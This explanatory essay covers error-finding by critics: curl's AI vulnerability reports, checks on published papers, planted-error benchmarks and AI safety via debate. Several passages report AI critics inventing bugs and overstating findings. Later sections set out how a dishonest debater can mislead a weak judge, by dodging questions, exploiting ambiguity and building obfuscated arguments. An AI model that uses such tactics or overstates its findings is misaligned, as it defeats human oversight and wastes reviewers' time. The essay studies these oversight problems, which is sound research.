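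### When a true objection doesn't matter

Professional teams with the newest AI models still overstate what they find. An analysis of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one and judged three to be false positives (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. As of the newsletter *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg, the team had treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

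The largest batch, 45 claimed vulnerabilities, came in November 2026 from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source software. Most involved very unusual uses of the program.

| Verdict of the curl team | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 11% identified vulnerabilities and 91% identified real faults. The completely wrong claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

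The 11% also depends on what curl's team counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says the project had recently become stricter about this because AI systems kept finding odd combinations of settings that nobody would use. Similarly, an appeals court may agree that a trial judge erred but call the error harmless. Unlike the court, curl's team records true but unimportant objections separately, so a scorer can see both figures.

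A count of confirmed flaws also doesn't measure how serious they are. One report in September 2026 mattered more than the 45 in the later batch. An Anthropic employee using the same scanner reported a flaw that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team rated it high severity, the third such rating since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

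### Volunteers who check published papers

In 2024, a paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils made headlines around the world. It compared people's estimated exposure to one chemical, 34,700 nanograms a day, with a daily safe limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The paper gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out that 7,000 × 60 is 420,000, so the estimated exposure was about 8% of the limit rather than over 80%. The journal published a correction, though the researchers maintained that their overall conclusion held.

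*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a way to check published averages using only arithmetic. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 therefore contains a mistake. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers and received it for nine. All nine contained a reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. These nine may not be representative, because papers whose data were shared may differ from the other 12.

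Other volunteers check the images in published papers. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who became well known for this work, examined images in 20,621 biomedical papers with Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016) reported problems in 3.8% of them. Typically, the same photograph, sometimes rotated or cropped, was presented as the result of two different experiments.

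How often journals act on such objections depends heavily on the journal. In a 2018 follow-up, Bik and colleagues screened 960 papers from *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found inappropriate duplication in 59. The journal corrected 41 and retracted five, so 78% of the objections led to action. But people at the journal worked on the study and were committed to following up each case. Bik has said that most papers in the much larger set from the first study had not been corrected or retracted five years after she reported them. This doesn't show that those objections were false. Anyone can check them by comparing the photographs, and a journal may do nothing because an inquiry is slow, the researchers don't reply, or the editor wants to avoid a dispute.

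### Checking papers by machine

The program statcheck checks psychology papers for mismatched statistics. A typical paper reports a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data the test had to work with) and a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Statcheck can recalculate the *p*-value from the other two figures. Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran it on more than 250,000 *p*-values and found that half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency. In one in eight papers, a mismatch may have changed whether the result counted as statistically significant.

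Statcheck wrongly flags some *p*-values that differ from its own calculations for a good reason. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a *p*-value of 0.018. Statcheck would normally calculate 0.036. The smaller number is correct if the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, but the program may still flag it unless the paper uses wording it can recognise. Corrections for running many tests at once cause similar false alarms, and the program can't read results that depart from the standard format.

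Nuijten and colleagues later compared statcheck with checks by hand. Depending on the settings, it caught between 85% and 100% of the inconsistencies it could read and correctly passed between 96% and 100% of consistent results. Even at the lowest of these rates, it was about 21 times as likely to flag an inconsistent result as a consistent one. But if one result in ten is inconsistent, about 30% of its flags would be false alarms at those rates.

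In 2016 one of statcheck's developers, Chris Hartgerink, posted automated reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. For many of the papers, the program had found no errors. Some psychologists welcomed the scrutiny, but the German Psychological Society objected that researchers had to defend themselves in public against flags that nobody had checked. The work of sorting good flags from bad had passed from Hartgerink to the researchers whose papers were flagged.

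General-purpose AI systems can look for a wider range of errors. Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to search AI research papers for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas and miscalculations. Human experts examined 316 of these alleged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Another service, YesNoError, did worse in a small outside check. Gibney (2025) reported in *Nature* that Nick Brown, who co-developed the GRIM test, had looked at 40 papers the service had flagged and found false positives in 14. Most of the problems he saw concerned the writing. Both samples contain only work that an AI system had flagged, so they don't measure what share of all errors the systems catch.

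### Proof instead of credentials

In both software and science, outsiders do best when others can check their objections directly, because the critic's reputation and qualifications then matter very little. A maintainer can run a stranger's program to see whether it crashes curl, and an editor can check a reported arithmetic error by multiplying 7,000 by 60.

Producing the proof can still take great skill. Before he worked on the GRIM test, Brown had spent his career in computing. As a part-time master's student, he doubted a famous claim that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to one. He recruited Alan Sokal, a physicist, and Harris Friedman, a psychologist, and in 2013 they showed that the mathematics behind the number was meaningless. The journal withdrew the mathematical model. Brown had no credentials in psychology, but he could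 see that something was wrong, and he found a collaborator who could prove it. Even Stenberg, the expert whose software the outsiders attack, never went to university and has no formal qualification in the field. Since people can be skilled without having credentials, these cases don't show that untrained people can find experts' errors.

The proof also establishes less than critics tend to claim. A test case that reproduces a bug shows that a program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could exploit it. Two identical photographs show that an image was duplicated, which may be fraud or a careless mistake. An impossible average could be a typing error that doesn't affect the conclusion. Whoever evaluates a correct objection still needs expertise to decide what it means.

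### Making false objections more expensive

Maintainers and editors have considered several ways to shift more of the burden onto critics, but the evidence on most of them is thin. Curl has tried more of these than most projects, but it changed several things at once and had no comparison group.

If reporters had to pay a refundable deposit, those who turned out to be wrong would lose it. Suppose the deposit is $20 and a confirmed flaw earns $500. Someone with a 1% chance of being right expects to gain $5 and lose about $20, so submitting a report isn't worthwhile. Someone with a 15% chance expects to gain $75 and lose $17. The deposit would deter people who submit reports at random and keep the better critics, if they can judge their own chances. But Stenberg thinks many of the bad reporters sincerely believe they are helping, and they would expect to get their money back. Curl has never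 tried a deposit, partly because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would exclude some people with real findings. Without a bounty, even a good reporter would have little reason to risk $20.

Reputation scores have been tried and worked poorly. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report as invalid, but a new user can open another account. Users can evade bans the same way. In May 2025, curl began asking every reporter about AI use and immediately banning anyone who submitted slop. Two months later, only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine, and the volume kept rising until the end of the year.

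Requiring a demonstration is more promising because it tests the objection rather than the person. It would have stopped many of the invented flaws of 2025. But it filters out less than it once did, because Stenberg says an AI system can now produce a good reproducer after "a prompt or two". The 45 OSS-Scanner reports came with reproducers, and 41 described a real fault, but 40 of the 45 failed to show a vulnerability.

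The curl team has also tried to limit its own workload. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October it began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that volunteers could help assess them, at the risk of giving attackers an early look. Neither measure makes critics more accurate, though the public process may spread the work of assessing reports if enough competent people volunteer.

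The ERROR programme at the University of Bern, which began in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a published paper, plus a bonus for any errors they find. Reviewers get paid even if they find nothing, which weakens the incentive to invent problems, though the bonus leaves some of that incentive. The programme examines only papers whose authors agree to take part. Researchers who suspect a serious error in their own work have a reason to refuse, so the results can't show how common such errors are in science as a whole.

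## Tests in which the errors are known in advance

Researchers can avoid many of these scoring problems by planting the errors themselves. They put a mistake into a text they believe is sound and ask critics to review it. Because they know where the mistake is, they don't need a court, a maintainer or an editor to decide whether an objection to it is true. They can also give every critic the same text, so nobody looks skilled by choosing easy targets.

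### How the scoring works

FindTheFlaws, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, includes a short program that should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. The program skips any height that equals the one before it, so if the two tallest mountains are both 3,000 metres high, it prints only two heights. A critic who says that the program mishandles ties has found the error, but one who says that it sorts the heights in the wrong order has made a false objection, even though the program is faulty.

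Recall is easy to measure in such a test, since it is the share of planted errors that the critic names. Precision takes more work, because objections that match no planted error may still be correct, so the researchers have to check them. In one part of FindTheFlaws, a model wrote explanations of whether 648 programs worked. All the explanations reached the right verdict, but expert reviewers found problems in 323 of them, which Recchia and colleagues left out of their main analysis. If they had assumed that all the explanations were sound, they would have counted many correct objections as false alarms.

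Suppose researchers plant one error in each of 50 texts and leave another 50 alone. A critic raises 80 objections, and 30 of them match planted errors, so recall is 60%. If the other 50 objections are all false, precision is 37.5%. If ten of them turn out to describe natural errors, precision is 50%. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the critic found about 60% of them too, so the texts contained roughly 10 / 0.6, or 17, natural errors.

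The 50 unaltered texts are essential, because they show how often the critic condemns sound work.

### What trained reviewers miss

The best-known human results come from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation into a paper that the journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

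Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a training session, some received a self-study package, and the rest got no training. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a slight effect.

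The major error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could have made the groups different from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A sizeable minority therefore recommended rejection without mentioning this error.

These counts may understate what the reviewers could have found. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Journals also usually consult more than one reviewer. If two reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find 51%, although the real figure would be lower because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

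Experts therefore leave many errors for others to find, but these are errors that people trained in the field overlooked. Neither trial included laypeople, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors an outsider would have caught. The reported results also cover only the planted errors, so they give the reviewers' recall but not their precision.

### When a model writes the objections

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of AI assistance at OpenAI, in which people were asked to find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage. One passage is a story about an unusually hands-on king who is revealed at the end to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned the game.

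In one part of the study, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted in each. Raters who could see a model's critiques found the planted flaw about 50% more often than raters who worked alone. They also found about 50% more flaws in ordinary summaries, mostly by adopting the model's objections.

This is closer to a test of non-experts than the *BMJ* trials were, because anyone who reads the passage can check the summary. The raters still had to sort good objections from bad ones. Saunders and colleagues had the model produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so they also trained it to estimate whether each summary had a flaw and whether each critique was valid and useful.

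OpenAI then moved to a harder task, reviewing computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers used these examples to train a critic called CriticGPT. Raters agreed more when they were given the description of a known bug, which suggests that planted errors also make critiques easier to score.

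Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The researchers also thought that some bugs were very hard to spot and that the contractors didn't know some of the specialised software libraries. They noted that better human reviewers surely exist.

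CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 samples for each piece of code and choosing the critiques with the highest value of

predicted quality + *k* × number of passages criticised

where the predicted quality comes from a model trained on human ratings. A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which find more bugs at the price of more false alarms. Adding a person helped more. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented problems. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so their main contribution was to filter the model's objections.

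Newer models catch more errors and reject less correct work. FindTheFlaws includes 633 short programs, half of them with a planted bug. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o rejected 58% of the faulty programs and 17% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. OpenAI's o3-mini, released a few months later, rejected 98% of the faulty programs and 3% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 28, which was close to a human programmer's performance. The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4o, because Recchia and colleagues had picked bugs that an earlier GPT-4 model missed. But the better reports that curl received in 2026 also suggest that newer models have improved.

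### Right verdict, wrong reason

The score on those short programs measures only whether the model called each program faulty. Elsewhere in FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues separately scored whether a model rejected a flawed solution and whether it named the error that experts had recorded.

The difference is clearest in a set of 191 graduate-level science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked the solutions and usually rewrote the flawed ones to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

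| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Recorded error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected most of the correct solutions, so its excellent result in the first column is less impressive than it looks. The verdicts of GPT-4o and o3-mini are equally informative, with likelihood ratios of about 2.2, but o3-mini named the recorded error far more often.

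For every 100 flawed solutions, o3-mini rejected 96 but named the recorded error in only 62. Some of the other 34 rejections were probably based on mistaken objections, since the model also rejected 45% of the correct solutions. At that rate, it would have rejected about 17 of the 38 flawed solutions whose error it did not name.

Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Experts can reasonably disagree about which step of a bad argument goes wrong first. Even a model that had been told which solution was flawed, and could compare it with the correct one, picked the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time.

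A critic who rejects flawed work for the wrong reason still stops somebody from using it, which may be all a user needs if rejecting good work does little harm. But the author can't repair the work by following a false objection. A careful judge may even check the objection, see that it is wrong and accept the flawed work with more confidence than before. The critic has then made things worse, although scoring by verdict would count the rejection as correct.

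If researchers train a critic by rewarding it whenever it rejects flawed work, it can learn to react to superficial signs of weakness. Recchia and colleagues warn that such habits may stop working on harder problems. It is safer to count a detection only when the critic names the real error, and to report correct verdicts separately.

A right conclusion also makes bad reasoning harder to notice. Recchia and colleagues collected explanations that were right about whether a program worked but contained a mistake in the reasoning. The best model's account of the mistake matched an expert's in 24% of cases. A second expert's account matched the first's in 26%, largely because one of the two usually hadn't noticed any flaw. A critic of a legal brief that argues for the right result on bad grounds would face the same problem.

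FindTheFlaws also includes some legal reasoning. Models wrote arguments for both possible answers to ten questions about contract and evidence law, and nobody planted errors in the arguments. Three US lawyers reviewed every sentence. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two of them objected to it, and Recchia and colleagues excluded the 20% of sentences to which only one objected.

Another expert, reviewing the sentences independently, flagged 82% of the flawed ones and 4% of the sound ones, but gave the same explanation as the panel for only 59% of the flawed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the panel's explanation for 82%, although the Claude model that did the scoring may have favoured its style. Even with the most disputed sentences removed, experts therefore agree more readily that a legal argument is wrong than on what is wrong with it. A single expert's opinion would be an unreliable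 standard for judging a lay critic's objections.

### Errors planted in court decisions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, built a much larger legal test from 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments. They altered some of the judgments to create six kinds of error:

- the wrong charge
- a missing charge
- a prison term outside the legal limits
- a prison term that ignores aggravating or mitigating factors
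- a fine outside a fixed range
- a fine outside a range that depends on the sum of money involved

They then gave 14 models three tasks: detecting whether a judgment contained an error, classifying the error as one of charge, prison term or fine, and correcting it.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Classification accuracy | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 95% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88% | 92% | 73% |
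| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 89% | 51% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26% | 40% | 31% |

Qwen3-Max had the best correction score of the 14 models, but it got about a quarter of the corrections wrong even when told what kind of error to fix. LawLLM-7B, a small model built for legal work, was little better than guessing at detecting errors. Its success rates on faulty and sound judgments averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

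Correcting an error is hard partly because it takes more knowledge than objecting to it. A critic can see that a prison term exceeds the legal maximum without knowing what the right term would be. Li and colleagues also treat the original judgment as the correct answer, although a court could often have chosen another lawful sentence. Models were much worse at correcting missing charges than wrong ones. Omissions are also hard to spot in legal briefs.

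Li and colleagues also gave 150 judgments to human reviewers, who beat Qwen3-Max on classification (100 against 92 on a scale to 100) and on correction (70 against 54). The detection scores were oddly low, at 49.5 for the people and 48.5 for the model, probably because nearly all the sampled judgments were faulty. The measure averages one score for faulty judgments and another for sound ones, and the second would be zero if there were no sound judgments. A reviewer who caught 98% of the errors would then score about 49.5. If this is right, the people detected errors very well, but we can't tell from this sample how often they would have called a sound judgment faulty.

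### An error planted in a lawyer's argument

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested models in the role of a judge who receives a false statement from a lawyer. They took 120 US Supreme Court cases and gave each model the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments. They changed a single procedural fact in one side's excerpts, most often what the lower court had decided, but left the correct version in the case record. Eight models wrote 3,832 usable rulings in total.

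| How the ruling treated the planted error | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as fact | 111 | 2.9% |
| Named it and rejected it | 634 | 16.5% |
| Gave the true fact without mentioning the error | 2,988 | 78.0% |
| Did not address the point | 99 | 2.6% |

In the same rulings, the detection rate is about 17% if a judge has to name the error, or 95% if stating the true fact is enough. The stricter figure is the better measure of error-finding, because a model could state the true fact without noticing the error. Xie and colleagues had told the models to begin with the history of the case, including the lower court's decision. A model could copy that fact from the record without comparing it with the lawyer's version, or remember it from training, since these are published Supreme Court cases.

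However, a model may have detected the error without mentioning it, since judges have no duty to list every mistake a lawyer makes. The models named the error in 9% of rulings when the instructions gave only their role and task, and in 25% when the instructions also listed a judge's duties, such as weighing arguments against the evidence in the record. For Claude Opus 5 the rate rose from 53% to 84%, while GPT-5.6 Luna almost never named the error under either set of instructions. Some of the omissions therefore resulted from how the models interpreted the task. Even so, a reader who relied on a ruling that omitted the error would not learn that one of the lawyers had misstated the record.

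The 2.9% figure is uncertain. Another model classified the rulings, and three people checked a sample. A majority of them confirmed only five of the 15 rulings that the model had marked as repeating the error. Adjusting for the majority's judgements lowers the estimate to about 1%, while adjusting for each reader's judgements separately gives estimates from 0% to 13%. The rate was about the same whether the false statement came from the side that had really won the case or the side that had lost.

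These errors were also easy to check against the record. Models did worse when they had to weigh the quality of an argument. In another part of the study, models decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one specific review supported it. With basic instructions, the models sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. When they saw only the paper, they reached that same decision 31% of the time, so the reviews appear to have changed a substantial share of the decisions.

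### Easier or harder than natural errors

Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that a model critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce the rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than natural bugs that a human rater had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

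That comparison also has a selection effect, because it leaves out the natural bugs that no rater caught, which may be harder to find than any the contractors invented. CriticGPT later found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

AR-Bench shows how a planted error can be too easy to find. Given only the facts of a case and the judgment, Qwen3-Max correctly classified 91.8% of judgments as faulty or sound. Its accuracy rose to 97.1% when the document also included the original judge's reasoning, which no longer fitted an altered result. When Li and colleagues changed the reasoning to match, accuracy was 94.6%. Part of the model's success therefore came from detecting a mismatch between the reasoning and the result. A judge who has misunderstood the law will usually write reasons that fit the mistaken result, so a critic of a real judgment would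 usually lack that clue.

Planted errors are also limited to those that the person planting them can think of. A contractor who inserts a bug understands it, whereas experts' natural errors often come from gaps in their knowledge, which a reviewer with the same training may share. Recchia and colleagues add that deceptive AI systems may make different kinds of errors from those in their collection. Planted errors would therefore usefully supplement the random-sample test of briefs described earlier, but they couldn't replace its search for natural errors.

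That test could also separate the effect of training from the effect of motive, which court records mix together. Researchers could give the same briefs to lawyers and laypeople and pay half of each group for every objection that a judge accepts.

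## How debate uses critique, and how far the courtroom comparison holds

In debate, an AI system gains when it persuades a judge that its opponent is wrong, so every critic has a motive to object. The method's designers hoped the right rules would turn that motive towards the truth. Courts try to do the same with lawyers. But an appeals judge knows more law than many of the people who argue before her, while the judge in a debate may know less than either side.

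### The rules of a debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then argue in a fixed number of short statements. A human judge picks the system that said the most useful true thing. Developers would train the systems on many such debates. After training, a user could ask a question and read the answer without holding a debate.

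"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a user asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have changed her mind twice already, so the debate should continue until neither side can say anything that would change it again. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of every destination, and a debater who abandons that line, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses. If both sides argue as well as possible, the single line should lead the judge to the same answer as a review of all the arguments.

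This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If Bob can expose any false statement, Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth. But if Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would keep the sides equal by having one model play both, although two copies of a model presumably share many blind spots.

### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, to prove a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn from perfect debaters. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If two perfect debaters argue before this judge for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of all yes-or-no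 problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class almost certainly includes many problems that the judge could not solve alone.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice must say how many of her primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. The two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge can catch an error of two in 78,500 by checking Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

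But Bob may have to count the primes himself to find out which half is wrong. The theorem allows for this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

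Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. It doesn't show that training will produce debaters who play perfectly, or that people can judge them. One of their worries is that people tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion.

### Who knows more, the critic or the judge

A person who appeals without a lawyer is a weak critic before an expert judge, whereas in debate a capable AI system presents its critique to a judge who lacks expertise.

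| Setting | Critic | Judge | What the results mainly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal without a lawyer | Usually untrained | Expert | Whether untrained people can produce sound objections |
| Appeal with a lawyer | Trained | Expert | Whether trained critics' objections survive an expert's check |
| Bug report | Anyone from a beginner to a specialist | Expert who can run the program | How often outsiders' objections are true |
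| Debate | AI system that knows more than the judge | Less expert than either debater | Whether a judge can recognise a sound objection that she couldn't have produced |

Debate doesn't rely on untrained critics, so neither the poor record of appellants without lawyers nor their successes settles whether debate works. If an appeals court agreed with all five of the bookkeeper's objections to the law firm's brief, we would learn that she could find errors and that trained judges could recognise them, but not whether she could have judged a dispute between two law firms.

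A jury trial is a closer match, because lawyers and expert witnesses argue before people who know little about the subject. Irving and colleagues think that studying when legal arguments succeed or fail to reach the truth would help people design debates. But in most trials nobody knows for certain what the right verdict was, so it is hard to say how often jurors choose the wrong side.

Debate's rules also differ from a courtroom's. A lawyer has to argue for the client, while each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting one of its opponent's points, whereas an appeals court will overlook a harmless error. Debate needs this strict rule because the judge sees only one line of argument. The rule suits a chain of reasoning better than a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. For that kind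 of case, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

### Keeping misleading arguments out

Courts don't let lawyers tell a jury everything that might persuade it. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally allow relevant evidence but contain many exceptions, often because jurors might give the evidence too much weight. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or creating unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict evidence about a person's character, so in a trial over the shared driveway, a lawyer generally couldn't argue that one neighbour must have blocked it because he has always been quarrelsome.

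Developers could set similar limits in debate by training the systems to avoid certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. In court, though, the mediator is a trained judge who protects untrained jurors. If the debaters know more than any available person, nobody can fill that role for every kind of argument. A mediator who could recognise all misleading arguments would also have little need for a debate. Rules about the form of an argument would be easier to enforce, because the mediator could apply them without understanding the subject.

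Barnes and colleagues introduced a rule of this kind in their debates about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters had been dodging questions by pretending not to understand them. They also used ambiguous phrases and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. Under the rule, a debater could cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy wouldn't know which part of the argument had since come under attack. If the answers conflicted, the debater could show them to the judge. Human debaters can only approximate this, but developers can easily copy an AI system. Similarly, courts restrict second-hand statements because the other side can't cross-examine the person who originally made them.

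### Whether flaws are easier to confirm than to find

In debate, an AI system searches for errors and the judge only has to confirm them. This makes sense if confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, believes it is. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the hard part is knowing what to look for, which takes expertise. The two have argued about this online.

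Christiano's best example is software security. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one vulnerability, while a defender has to inspect the whole program. This makes it very hard to tell whether a program is secure, but a vulnerability is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Christiano looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them, and he asked for examples of real vulnerabilities that are hard to confirm.

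Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, and researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or 100 hours to confirm. In software, a critic whose reasoning nobody can follow can still prove that a flaw exists by carrying out the attack.

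Wentworth's best example is that he has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only later worked out that the position of the chair or screen had made him hold his head at an awkward angle. He thinks most products have faults like this. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the faults. If people delegate safety research to AI systems, he expects the work to be good in the ways they know how to check and bad in ways they don't.

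One reply is that a buyer who overlooks such faults is still better off than someone who has to design a chair from scratch. Wentworth answers that a single property could decide whether an AI system is safe, and if people can't check that property, checking others won't protect them. But debate could help with the sore neck. If a critic had told him that his screen was too low, which he hadn't known to ask about, he could have raised it and seen whether the pain stopped.

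Wentworth also cites jury trials, which he considers very unreliable. He infers that even when one lawyer points out a flaw in another's case, an ordinary juror won't be able to verify it. Another participant replied that jurors may have misunderstood or ignored their instructions.

The evidence from curl, the data-transfer program, supports Christiano on true objections, because its maintainers can often confirm a bug by running the program. But a judge doesn't know in advance which objections are true, and curl's maintainers sometimes spent hours disproving a false one. The evidence from law supports Wentworth better, because the bookkeeper could prove that the firm had cut a quotation short but didn't know whether the cut mattered.

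Even if judges could easily confirm every true objection, they would still have to decide what to conclude when a critic finds nothing wrong. A program, for example, may still have flaws after its maintainers have fixed all the reported ones.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can take advantage of this uncertainty. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the dishonest side makes a long argument for a false conclusion. Both sides know that the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows where.

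They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests show that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, and splits this into the claims that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. At least one half must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the missing factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each half, and almost every piece the judge examines will be true.

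The honest debater can offer a proof that the tests are reliable. But the dishonest debater can say that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is wrong but can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably see through this trick, because the two arguments look different. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater then argues from that claim and repeats the process. With ten independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the debater can be almost certain that at least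 one is false without knowing which.

Random checks help only if the argument's conclusion can still hold when a few steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. But if the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking about 29 gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong step in any argument that fails.

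Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check in this way. Experts often have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may come from experience, or from concepts a layperson doesn't have.

### Making the arguer find the mistake

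The 2023 protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out their whole case in a form that a human could check, which can take an enormous amount of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, looked for a way to keep debates short. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and says which. They break that claim down in the same way until they reach one that a human can judge.

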